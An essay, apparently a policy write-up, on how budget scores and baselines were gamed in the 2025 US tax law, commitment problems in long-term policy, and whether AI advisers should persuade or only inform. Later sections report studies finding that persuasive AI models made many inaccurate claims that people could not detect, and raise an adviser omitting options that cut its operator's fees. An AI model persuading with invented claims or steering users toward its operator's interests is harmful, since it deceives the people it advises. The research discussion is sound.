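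Senate Republicans solved this by changing the baseline. Their "current policy" baseline assumed that the 2017 tax cuts would continue whatever Congress did, so extending them counted as costing nothing. Roll Call's *Current policy debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts* (2025) notes that CBO had used a different baseline, "current law," for 40 years. But VerBruggen explains in *A Better Byrd Rule* that the switch broke no written rule, because the Byrd rule doesn't specify a baseline and the chair of the Senate Budget Committee generally decides questions of budget math. The chair was Lindsey Graham, a Republican. According to The Hill, the senator presiding over the debate ruled that he would uphold budgetary objections to the bill only if Graham agreed with them.

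CBO published estimates under both baselines:

| Version of the bill | Effect on ten-year deficits, current law | Effect on ten-year deficits, current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Senate's tax provisions | +$3.5 trillion | −$0.3 trillion |
| Whole Senate bill | +$3.3 trillion | −$0.5 trillion |
| Law as enacted | +$3.4 trillion | −$0.4 trillion |

The first row comes from CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), a letter to the committee's senior Democrat. Compliance with the Byrd rule depended on whether the tax provisions would increase deficits after 2034. According to the letter, they would under a current-law baseline but not under a current-policy baseline. The Senate bill's figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025), and the final law's figures come from the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful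 bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*.

The gap of about $3.8 trillion in the last row comes from the choice of baseline, not from different forecasts of economic growth. The same agency estimated the same law twice, and the government will borrow the same amount whichever baseline senators prefer. Suppose a tenant pays $2,000 a month and his lease ends in December. Renewing it for a year adds $24,000 to a budget that assumes he moves out, and nothing to one that assumes he keeps paying rent. Both figures are correct, but he needs the first to decide whether he can afford the apartment.

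The current-policy baseline has some merit. Most taxpayers would have seen the end of the 2017 tax cuts as a tax increase. The Concord Coalition's *Understanding the CBO baseline* predicted that Congress would extend the cuts, so a baseline in which they lapsed was a poor forecast. The usual baseline is also inconsistent, since the law requires CBO to assume that some large spending programs will continue past their expiry dates.

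The stronger objection is to scoring a tax cut against current law when Congress passes it and against current policy when Congress renews it. A tax cut of $100 billion a year that lasts five years scores at $500 billion under current law. Renewing it permanently then scores at zero under current policy. A sponsor could therefore seek the tax cut for a single year, scored at $100 billion, and seek to make it permanent the next year, scored at zero.

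The 2025 law used both methods. The Senate counted the old temporary tax cuts as permanent, and the law created new temporary ones, such as tax breaks for tips and overtime that end after 2028. CBO expects the law to add $4.1 trillion to deficits, including interest. The American Action Forum's *CBO estimates the fiscal impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill* reports that making ten of the law's temporary provisions permanent would add another $858 billion. If a future Senate uses the current-policy baseline again, it could extend those provisions and record little or no cost.

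Ignorance doesn't explain any of this. In February 2024, more than a year before the vote, CBO projected that federal debt would reach 116 percent of GDP by 2034. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's February 2024 Budget and Economic Outlook* warned that debt could reach 131 percent if Congress extended various expiring policies.

### What has followed in 2026

Under another law, the 2025 tax cuts should have led to spending cuts. That law requires the government to keep a running record of how much new laws add to deficits, and to cut spending automatically if the balance is too high. CBO (2025) explained that August how the tax law could trigger these cuts. Congress then used a sentence in a spending bill to set the balance to zero for all years. The White House (2026) reported in January that, as a result, no cuts were required.

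CBO still publishes the current-law figure. In March, its *Legislation Enacted in the First Session of the 119th Congress* (2026) estimated that laws passed in that session would add $3.5 trillion to deficits through 2034.

The rest of the Byrd rule still restrains the majority. This spring Senate Republicans began another reconciliation bill, worth nearly $72 billion and mostly for immigration enforcement. The Miami Herald reports that the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, objected to $1 billion for security related to a planned White House ballroom, and Republicans had to rethink that part of the bill. On June 4, a motion to waive the budget rules for one amendment received 52 votes to 47, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery's *Thursday, June 4, 2026* (2026), but failed because it needed 60.

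A majority seems to have more trouble with tests that others apply than with one that depends on its own chairman's figures. VerBruggen sees no reason to expect either party to refrain from using the new baseline, and wants Congress to require the current-law baseline by statute.

### When scores have changed bills

In 2021 House Democrats passed Build Back Better, a large social spending bill. To keep its score down, they set several programs to expire early, including an expanded child tax credit that would end after one more year. Republicans asked CBO what the bill would cost if those programs became permanent, and CBO estimated that it would add about $3 trillion to deficits over ten years, many times the official figure. Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed, cited CBO when he rejected the bill that December. He had other objections too, so the estimate may have been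 only part of the reason. Congress later passed a much smaller bill, the Inflation Reduction Act, which CBO expected to reduce deficits slightly.

Lindsey Graham was one of the Republicans who asked for the estimate. In 2021 he wanted the public to see what temporary programs would cost if they continued, but in 2025 he ruled that continuing them cost nothing. A good forecast can gain influence because someone's opponents want to use it, but that safeguard is weaker when the opponents don't have enough votes.

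Scores have also mattered for reasons other than the deficit. In 2017 CBO estimated that a Senate bill to replace much of the 2010 health care law would leave 22 million more people uninsured by 2026. Senator Susan Collins cited the analysis when she announced that she would vote against taking up the bill, and the repeal effort later narrowly failed. But much of that increase would have come within a few years, so the episode is better evidence that legislators respond to forecasts in general than that they respond to distant ones.

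The public never sees much of CBO's influence. Its analysts answer thousands of requests for help each year and keep early estimates confidential until a proposal becomes public. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) describes committees revising their drafts as the estimates come in. If a senator drops an idea because a private estimate was too high, nobody outside the office may hear about it.

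CBO's record also suggests that political demand for restraint matters more than the forecasts. Joyce describes how Congress used reconciliation mainly to reduce deficits in the 1980s and 1990s, and the budget was in surplus from 1998 to 2001, with help from a strong economy. Since the late 1990s, with CBO still scoring bills, Congress has more often used reconciliation for tax cuts and spending increases that add to deficits.

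Evidence also comes from other countries, dozens of which now have independent fiscal councils that check government budgets. In 2011 the economist Jeffrey Frankel found that official budget forecasts in 33 countries had been too optimistic on average, and more so at longer horizons. In 2019 Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues reported that countries with fiscal councils tended to forecast their budgets more accurately and less optimistically, and to comply better with their own fiscal rules. Careful governments may be more likely to set up a council, so these correlations probably overstate what the councils achieve. Earlier work by Debrun and Tidiane Kinda at the International Monetary Fund found that having a council made little difference by itself, while councils with features such as real independence were associated with stronger budgets.

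A government can also get rid of an adviser it dislikes. Hungary set up a fiscal council in 2009, and the next year a new government cut most of its funding after the council criticized the budget. But ignoring an adviser can make borrowing more expensive. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from its Office for Budget Responsibility. Investors sold British bonds, and the government abandoned most of the cuts within weeks. Investors were reacting to the cuts as well as the missing forecast, but withholding a forecast gives lenders reason to assume the worst.

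### What cheap AI scoring would add

AI could produce more scores. In *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who led the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, says he would now choose AI systems over 20 of its staff. He was talking about fairly routine analysis, and much of budget scoring is fairly routine. CBO is also short of capacity. The number of bills waiting for an estimate rose 40 percent in six months, to 395 (Bureaucracy Times, *CBO's Backlog of Congressional Cost Estimates Surges 40% in Six Months*, 2026). CBO generally can't prepare estimates for legislators who aren't committee or party leaders. An AI could give any member a score for any amendment, even during the hours of rapid voting at the end of a reconciliation debate.

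This would help most with small bills. The largest ones already get scores, and the 2025 tax law got two.

CBO already publishes 30-year budget projections every year, and the Social Security trustees publish 75-year ones. The trustees have warned for decades that the program's retirement fund will run short, and their most recent projections put the shortfall in the early 2030s. In December 2024 Congress still raised benefits for some retired public employees, after CBO had estimated that this would bring the shortfall about six months closer. AI could add a long-run estimate for every bill, which would make it harder to overlook what each one contributes to the total, but the benefits bill already had an estimate and passed easily.

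Very long forecasts have sometimes changed policy when a law made them binding. The law that created CLASS required premiums high enough to keep the program solvent for 75 years. In October 2011 the health department announced that it saw no workable way to launch the program under those terms, and Congress later repealed it. When Congress rescued Social Security in 1983, it aimed to balance the program over 75 years. One measure, a higher retirement age, began to take effect only in 2000, so a ten-year score would have counted none of its savings.

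These were programs with their own premiums or taxes, and most bills are harder to judge over such a long period. If a forecaster underestimates annual economic growth by half a percentage point, the economy will be 16 percent larger than expected after 30 years and 45 percent larger after 75, so a sponsor who could choose the growth rate could make almost any tax cut look affordable.

### How a longer window would be gamed

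A longer scoring window would prevent some evasions but make others more advantageous. This table shows how four versions of a policy costing $100 billion a year would score when Congress first passed them.

| Design of the policy | 10-year score | 30-year score | Actual 30-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts now and is permanent | $1.0 trillion | $3.0 trillion | $3.0 trillion |
| "Expires" after 5 years, but Congress keeps renewing it | $0.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $3.0 trillion |
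| Starts in year 6 | $0.5 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| Starts in year 11 | $0 | $2.0 trillion | $2.0 trillion |

A 30-year window includes costs that start late, but it would give sponsors even more reason to use a false expiry date. If a policy with a steady annual cost is officially due to expire after five years but is then extended, a 30-year score omits five sixths of its cost instead of the half omitted from a ten-year score.

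Congress could also promise savings in the distant future. Suppose it cuts taxes by $100 billion a year for ten years and pays for it by cutting spending by $200 billion a year in years 26 to 30. Both add up to $1 trillion, so the 30-year score is zero. But at an interest rate of 3 percent, the tax cut costs $853 billion in today's money and the savings are worth only about $437 billion. Discounting would show that gap, though it wouldn't make a future Congress more likely to carry out the spending cuts.

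Under the Byrd rule, a longer window would permit more borrowing. The rule excludes only deficits after the window, so with a 30-year window a simple majority could pass a tax cut lasting 30 years instead of ten. In 2017 Senator Pat Toomey suggested a longer window for roughly this reason. VerBruggen recommends capping the window at ten years by law.

AI would also help Congress game the scoring rules. In 2003 a majority of senators opposed cutting taxes by more than $350 billion, and Congress passed a tax cut that used expiry dates to score at $349.7 billion. The drafters had a limited number of official estimates to work with. With an AI copy of CBO's methods that cost little to run, a committee could test thousands of start and expiry dates overnight and pick the most generous bill that stayed under the limit. An intent-aligned adviser would do this if the committee asked.

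A better use of AI might be to estimate how likely Congress is to renew a temporary law, which CBO leaves out. If the five-year tax cut has an 80 percent chance of renewal for the rest of the decade, its expected cost is $500 billion + (0.8 × $500 billion) = $900 billion. Forecasters could draw on past cases, including the tax cuts of 2001 and 2017, and a false expiry date would lower a bill's estimated cost by much less. A truly temporary measure, such as emergency aid in a recession, could still get a low score, but only if its sponsors convinced the forecaster that it would end.

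## Whether voters and governments believe in long-term payoffs

People asked to pay now for a later benefit have to guess whether later governments will keep the policy, and CBO leaves this uncertainty out of its scores. Suppose a town's leaders want each household to pay $100 this year into a fund for a sea wall, which the next government is supposed to build. The wall would save each household $150 in today's money, so each gains $50 if the wall is certain to be built. But if there is a 40 percent chance that the next government will spend the fund on something the household doesn't value, the promise is worth only 0.6 × $150 = $90, and the household should vote no.

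Even if an AI adviser correctly forecast that the wall would save $150, the household would change its vote only if it also believed that the chance of getting the wall was above two thirds. If the project depended on five governments in a row, each would have to be about 92 percent likely to continue it.

### Why well-meaning governments break promises

A new government with different priorities may break its predecessor's promises. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government may also break its own promise, even when its aims haven't changed and it knows exactly what its actions will do. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. Using invented numbers, suppose houses there would be worth $3 million more to their owners than they cost to build. Floods would do $10 million of damage, and levees to prevent it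 would cost taxpayers $6 million.

| Outcome | Owners | Taxpayers | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| No houses | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Houses without levees | −$7 million | $0 | −$7 million |
| Houses with levees | +$3 million | −$6 million | −$3 million |

Today's government announces that the town will never build levees. If people believed this, nobody would build houses. But once the houses are there, the next government can cut the town's loss from $7 million to $3 million by building levees, so it does. The owners build because they expect this. The town ends up $3 million worse off than if levees had been impossible.

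In the general model, people first make a choice *x*₁, such as how many houses to build, and a government later chooses a policy π₂, such as how many levees. Let *A* be the effect on social welfare of a little more π₂ after people have made their choice, and let *B* be the effect of a little more *x*₁. The later government stops where *A* = 0. The best plan made in advance instead satisfies

*A* + (∂*x*₁/∂π₂) × *B* = 0,

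where ∂*x*₁/∂π₂ measures how much people's early choice responds to the policy they expect. On the flood plain, people who expect more levees build more houses, which makes the town worse off. The best plan therefore has fewer levees than the later government will want.

Kydland and Prescott say the failure is "not due to myopia," so a better forecast wouldn't prevent it. AI advisers could make it worse. Some families might now stay off the flood plain because they believe the town's announcement, but an adviser that accounted for the next government's incentives would tell them to build.

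Kydland and Prescott recommend following rules, such as a law against building on the flood plain. A rule can still be flexible. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that it can set out in advance how policy will respond to different circumstances. Governments can keep to such rules over time, as they do with patents. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but governments keep protecting patents because they want more inventions.

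### When governments have invested anyway

Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the Long Term*, uses the history of pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to explain why some elected governments accept costs now for larger benefits later. Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, summarizes the conditions that make this most likely. Politicians need to feel fairly safe from losing the next election and agree that the policy will bring long-term returns and probably won't fail. Political institutions also need to give well-organized groups good reason to accept the investment.

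That condition about organized groups helps explain a surprising contrast in *The Politics of When* (Jacobs 2008). Despite its radical reputation, Margaret Thatcher's 1986 pension reform in Britain mostly postponed losses by cutting the benefits of future pensioners. American reforms in 1977 and 1983 cut benefits less but cost people far more at the time. The 1977 law imposed costs of more than 0.4 percent of GDP a year in its first four years, and the 1983 law imposed more than half a percent a year through 1989.

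Thatcher had a disciplined majority in a centralized system, while opponents of the American reforms had many more chances to block them, so one might have expected Britain to make the harder choice. Jacobs argues that interest groups look further ahead than most voters do, but would rather shift a long-term problem onto somebody else than pay to solve it. They accept an investment when they can't shift the cost. Where power is widely shared, several groups may be strong enough to stop others from shifting the cost onto them, and paying early becomes the best option available to all of them.

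Forecasts mainly affect the returns people expect, and the American forecasts for Social Security were too optimistic. The 1977 law was supposed to make further increases in contributions unnecessary until 2029, but Congress had to rescue the program six years later. The 1983 law was then projected to keep it solvent until 2060, but the trustees now expect a shortfall in the early 2030s. Politicians largely kept their promise by letting the retirement age rise as the 1983 law required, but the forecast still failed, so voters have reason to doubt forecasts as well as promises. AI might give them less reason to doubt the forecasts.

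### How much of voters' impatience is doubt

To test how much such doubts matter, the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews ran an experiment in 2008 with a national sample of Americans, which they reported in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012). Everyone read about a reform that would raise Social Security taxes and trim benefits now to prevent much larger tax increases and cuts later. Some read that the crisis would otherwise come in five years, and others read that it would come in 40.

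Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, report that support was nearly 20 percent higher when the crisis was five years away. The timing mattered only to people who had little trust in government, and the gap shrank when people read that the government could carry out the reform fairly easily. Jacobs and Matthews found little evidence that people cared less about benefits simply because they came later, or opposed the reform because they expected to be dead by then.

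The 40-year version was also a worse deal, because people would pay the annual cost for much longer before they benefited. Forty years of payments had a present value of about $14,100, while five years of the same payments would come to about $2,800, so some loss of support was reasonable. But this can't easily explain why only distrustful people reacted to the delay. Trust made no significant difference to how long people spent on the description or whether they understood the timing, so more careful reading doesn't explain it either. A bigger weakness is that only 25 people gave the most trusting answer to a question about government waste, so the study had to combine them with the next most trusting group.

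Later evidence is mixed. *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, a survey experiment by Henrik Christensen and Lauri Rapeli, found only a slight preference for policies with more immediate rewards. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The most patient people put about $2 million more into preparation than the least patient, while trust in politicians made no clear difference. This is some evidence for real impatience, but *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that standard questions about patience tend to capture attitudes to risk as well. Trust may also have mattered less here because people who distrust the government have reason to doubt its promises of relief too.

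*Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) varies which institution makes a promise while keeping the promise the same. In one experiment, Americans considered raising the gas tax by a few cents a gallon to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher if local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the repairs than if Congress would, according to *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015). Among conservatives, replacing Congress with local governments doubled support. Many people who object to a tax may want better roads but doubt that they will get them.

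### Why voters reward relief more than preparation

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Spending on preparation, such as flood protection and firefighter training, brought the party no detectable gain.

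Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on disaster preparation prevented $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The margin of error is wide, roughly $3 to $27 for the long-run figure, and additional spending might prevent less damage per dollar than the average. But even $3 would be a good return.

Their results don't fit simple short-sightedness very well. Voters responded about as strongly to relief over the three years before an election as to relief in the final year. They also rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, and not when it paid for things like clearing debris. Preparation may therefore go unrewarded partly because its benefits are spread over a whole community. Only 0.4 percent of preparation money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward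 preparation money they received personally.

Another explanation is ignorance, which AI advisers might cure. But voters don't need much persuading that disaster preparation is worthwhile. In a study by Bechtel and Mannino, people who were told nothing about its benefits put an average of $44 million of their $100 million into preparation. People who were told that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion put in about $5 million more, a modest increase given the size of the claimed savings. Federal spending from 1985 to 2010, by contrast, was about thirty times higher on relief than on preparation.

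Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, found even stronger support. In their survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent would do the opposite. They also asked about imaginary governors running for re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

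People may give sensible answers in a survey and vote differently. To check this, Gilens and colleagues looked at 11 proposals for disaster preparation that state legislatures had put to voters in general elections. Nine (82 percent) passed, compared with 75 percent of all proposals put to voters this way. The difference means little with so few cases, but voters clearly don't always reject preparation when they see its cost.

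Gilens and colleagues suggest that incumbents get no credit for prevention because few voters hear about it. People can read what the money is for in a survey question or on a ballot paper, but a new levee rarely makes the news. Politicians may also be misinformed about what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* describes research in which legislators typically thought the public cared more about help after a disaster than about preparedness.

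An AI adviser could correct both mistakes. It could tell a voter what the governor had spent on levees and estimate the damage the levees had prevented, which nobody can see directly. It could also tell the governor what voters want. But the voter would have to ask, and interest in disasters fades. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

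Even a preparation program that voters like can end with a change of government. In the late 1990s FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. The change in the Democrats' vote share from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 points more favorable to them in counties with these grants than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain this. The new Bush administration canceled the program in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake hit an area the program had helped prepare.

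### Making promises harder to break

Jacobs and Matthews found that people were more willing to pay for public goods, from environmental protection to border control, if the taxes went into a trust fund that could legally be used for only one purpose. But a fund can reassure voters more than it should. Social Security's fund invests its surpluses in government bonds, so the Treasury can spend the money on other things. In 2004 Sita Nataraj and John Shoven reported evidence that, since the late 1960s, surpluses in federal trust funds had tended to coincide with larger deficits in the rest of the budget. Social Security's fund gave retirees a stronger claim to their benefits, but may not have made the government save more.

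Canada protected its pension money better. Reforms in the late 1990s raised contributions from under 6 percent of covered earnings to 9.9 percent by 2003 and gave the money to a separate board to invest in financial markets. Major changes need the consent of two thirds of the provinces, representing two thirds of the population. By 2025 the fund held more than C$700 billion, partly because of good investment returns. Still, no fund is completely safe. In 2023 Alberta's government published a report claiming that the province could take more than half of the money if it left the plan. In 2010 and 2011 Hungary's government pressed nearly everyone with a compulsory private pension to hand their savings to the state.

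Another approach is to give decisions to officials who don't face elections. This did little to reassure people in Jacobs and Matthews's experiments, although it may work in practice. Kydland and Prescott argued that governments tempted to reduce unemployment will cause inflation, which people come to expect, so prices rise faster but unemployment doesn't fall. Many countries have since made their central banks more independent. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers reported that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no clear loss of growth. Countries that dislike inflation may also be more likely to make their central banks independent, so independence may not fully explain the lower inflation.

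Wales has a broader law, the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies to take account of long-term effects. It also created a commissioner who can review their decisions and make recommendations but can't overrule them. In 2019 the Welsh government rejected a roughly £1.4 billion motorway that the commissioner had opposed. The first minister cited the cost as well as the environment, so he might have rejected it without the act. That year a judge refused to let campaigners use the act to challenge a school closure, calling its duty vague and aspirational. There is little evidence on what Welsh governments would have done without the law.

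Such offices are also easy to close or weaken. Boston writes that even far-sighted leaders "cannot bind their successors." Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and didn't replace him when his term ended. Hungary had an independent ombudsman for future generations but later reduced the post to a deputy's.

A government can sometimes avoid the problem by finishing the investment quickly. Jacobs and Matthews note that politicians can divert money more easily than what it has bought. A future government could spend a sea wall fund on something else, but it would have little reason to demolish a wall. If the town can build a useful half of the wall this year for $50 a household, each household risks only the other $50 on the next government's promise.

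### What AI counsel could add

Oxford Martin School's *Seeing the wood for the trees* distinguishes legal instruments, which limit the room for short-term decisions, from units that improve foresight, and expects AI to help with foresight. AI could also make it harder to break a promise unnoticed by comparing the sea wall fund's accounts with the town's plans and alerting every household when money went elsewhere. If the risk of exposure raised the chance of getting the wall from 60 to 70 percent, the promise would be worth $105 and the household should vote yes.

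This works only if voters would punish the government for breaking its word. In the flood plain case, many voters would want the government to break its promise about levees once their neighbors' houses were at risk, so they would be unlikely to punish it when an AI reported the broken promise.

AI could also explain a policy to each voter, which might help if people distrust complicated reforms. There is some evidence that voters learn from chatbots. In 2025 Lennart Luettgau and colleagues reported that British people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as those who searched the internet. Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Giacomo Opocher gave some Californians a chatbot based on the state's official guide to ballot measures, and found that it helped them answer detailed questions. Neither experiment tested whether people became more willing to pay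 for distant benefits, and no good experiment seems to have done so yet.

A candid AI adviser could increase or reduce voters' support for long-term policies, because it would explain the risks as well as the benefits. It might tell a voter that a trust fund offers less protection than its name suggests, or that a policy has only an even chance of surviving the next election. Some voters would then oppose a policy they would otherwise have supported, and they might be right to.

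A forecast like that can also affect whether the policy survives. Suppose a government promises a carbon tax that will rise for 20 years. If companies believe the promise, they build cleaner plants and have a reason to defend the tax against rivals that didn't. If their AI advisers predict that the next government will probably repeal the tax, they don't build the plants, and the tax has fewer defenders when that government takes office.

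## Whether an adviser should persuade or only inform

Many people hear an accurate forecast and carry on as before, so an adviser might do more good by arguing with them. For example, a 37-year-old who has left her job might want to cash in the $20,000 in her old employer's pension plan to pay for a new kitchen. She would receive $13,600 after a 10 percent penalty and 22 percent income tax. If she leaves the money alone and it grows by 5 percent a year after inflation, she will have about $86,000 at 67.

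An adviser that only informs would give her these figures and, if she still wanted the money, fill in the form. A persuasive one would also argue for waiting. It might remind her how worried she was about retirement last year, suggest a cheaper kitchen and bring the subject up again the next day. A rule-keeping adviser would make her wait 30 days before taking anything out of her pension, as she had told it to a year earlier.

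### Respecting her choice

The best argument for only informing her is that she knows things her adviser doesn't. Her kitchen wiring may be dangerous, or she may have an illness she hasn't mentioned. She may think 30 years in a pleasant home are worth more to her than a larger pension. She will also live with the result. And if her adviser argues with every choice it thinks unwise, she may stop consulting it.

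But there is no neutral way to state a projection. If she draws 4 percent a year from her $86,000, she will get about $290 a month, which sounds much less impressive. Her adviser has to decide which figure to put first, and either choice will influence her a little.

Under Christiano's definition, whether the adviser should persuade depends on what the saver wants. If she wants someone to talk her out of a mistake, an adviser that only recites two figures and hands her the form is making little effort to do what she wants. But the definition gives the adviser no reason to go further if she wants only the figures.

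### Choice engines

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that somebody always has to decide how to present people's options. They argued for presenting options in ways that leave people better off "as judged by themselves," while letting anyone choose differently. In 2013 Thaler and Will Tucker described "choice engines," software that helps a customer choose by combining data about products with data about her habits. Sunstein has since argued that AI could make these engines much more personal, and that they could help correct for ignorance and present bias.

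A choice engine for the saver might list moving her pension to her new employer's plan first and cashing it in last, with the tax and penalty shown beside the cash-out option. She could still cash it in with one more click. This is a mild form of persuasion, and many people would probably welcome it.

The economist Robert Sugden and his colleagues object that this approach assumes people have consistent preferences underneath their biases. The saver may want both a kitchen and a pension. To work out what she would choose without bias, the software has to decide how much of her impatience is a mistake, and some of it may be reasonable doubt about whether she will live to enjoy the money. Sunstein also warns that companies could use choice engines to exploit the biases the software is supposed to correct.

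Whether persuading someone counts as intent-aligned depends on which of Gabriel's meanings of "what she wants" the adviser follows. If it follows her instructions, it should stop arguing when she tells it to. If it follows the preferences she would have if she were informed and rational, it could keep arguing, but she would have no way to check its guess about those preferences.

### A rule she made earlier

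An adviser that enforces the saver's own rule has to guess less about what she wants, because she foresaw a conflict between her wishes and said which should take priority. Customers in the Philippines did the same when they opened accounts that blocked withdrawals. The saver can also decide in advance how hard her adviser may push. She might let it remind her once, argue with her for ten minutes, or ask her to call her sister before it releases the money.

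The main objection is that she knew less when she made the rule than she does now. If her roof has just collapsed, the rule may stop her from doing something sensible. A short wait is therefore much safer than a ban. Suppose waiting 30 days costs her $300 in borrowing when she really needs the money, while withdrawing on an impulse costs her at least the $2,000 penalty. If one withdrawal in five is an impulse that would pass within the month, the wait saves her an average of 0.2 × $2,000 = $400 per withdrawal and costs her 0.8 × $300 = $240. It is therefore worth having even if most of her withdrawals are well considered.

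Christiano's definition leaves open whether an adviser should follow a rule a person made earlier or what she wants a year later. I think the adviser should usually follow the earlier instruction when she made it for exactly this situation and the wait is short. The case for following it is weaker when something has happened that she didn't foresee, so she would do well to include an exception for emergencies in the rule.

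### What AI persuasion can do

The case for letting an adviser persuade depends partly on how well AI persuades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 AI models argue for positions on 707 British political issues. They collected 76,977 responses, in which people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes.

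Models instructed to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to each person added less than one point. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

However, the most persuasive models tended to be the least accurate. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI designed for maximum persuasion would move people who initially disagreed by about 26 points, and that 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. The inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to persuade people, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that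 a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). An adviser that a company trained to win arguments might therefore give the saver some invented reasons to wait along with good ones.

Rand also worked on a study in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues, who tested chatbots on voters before three elections. Among 2,306 Americans in 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the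 researchers had told them to stick to facts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign.

AI has since been more persuasive than expert humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI remained more persuasive even after the debaters practiced against it, and the two were equal only when the researchers made AI write as slowly and briefly as a human. AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says, since it normally made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation but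 only about 12 under these limits.

This is a poor way to persuade someone who has to live with the result. People in the experiment could hardly tell when an AI was giving them false information. The share of its claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that it had made things up. The saver may be no better at spotting a false claim about pension law.

### Changing minds and changing behavior

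The saver already believes in saving for retirement, so changing her opinions may not help much. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what nearly 15,000 people did after an AI tried to persuade them. Compared with people who had talked to an AI about an unrelated topic, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another.

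Of eight strategies, having the AI concentrate on facts about the issue changed people's attitudes the most but raised the signing rate the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the methods raised it by 23.7. The effects on signing were concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

The saver is in a similar position to those supporters, so her adviser might do more good by working out how she could pay for the kitchen over two years than by giving her more facts about compound interest. But signing a petition takes a few minutes and no money, whereas she would have to live with her old kitchen. The experiments also didn't compare persuasion with neutral advice, so they can't show how much she would gain from an adviser that tried to persuade her.

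Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the debating experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a related experiment, people were asked to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those persuaded by an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those persuaded by professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. If the saver can cash in her pension whenever she likes, an adviser that relied on persuasion might have to persuade her again every few months for 30 years.

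These results also leave open how far AI can lead people to harm themselves. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuading people to give a few pence to a good cause is a weak test of that prediction. Researchers also know little about how AI persuades people when nobody tells it which methods to use. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that experiments like these don't record how often models use manipulative methods.

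### Who decides what the long term requires

The company that runs the saver's pension plan has its own reason to want her to wait, because it collects fees on her savings. If it charges 1 percent a year, her $20,000 will grow to about $65,000 by the time she is 67, instead of the $86,000 she would have without fees. She would still probably do better to leave the money invested than to cash it in, so an adviser trained by the company could argue for waiting without lying. But she might do even better by moving the money to a cheaper plan, and the company would have no reason to train its adviser to mention that.

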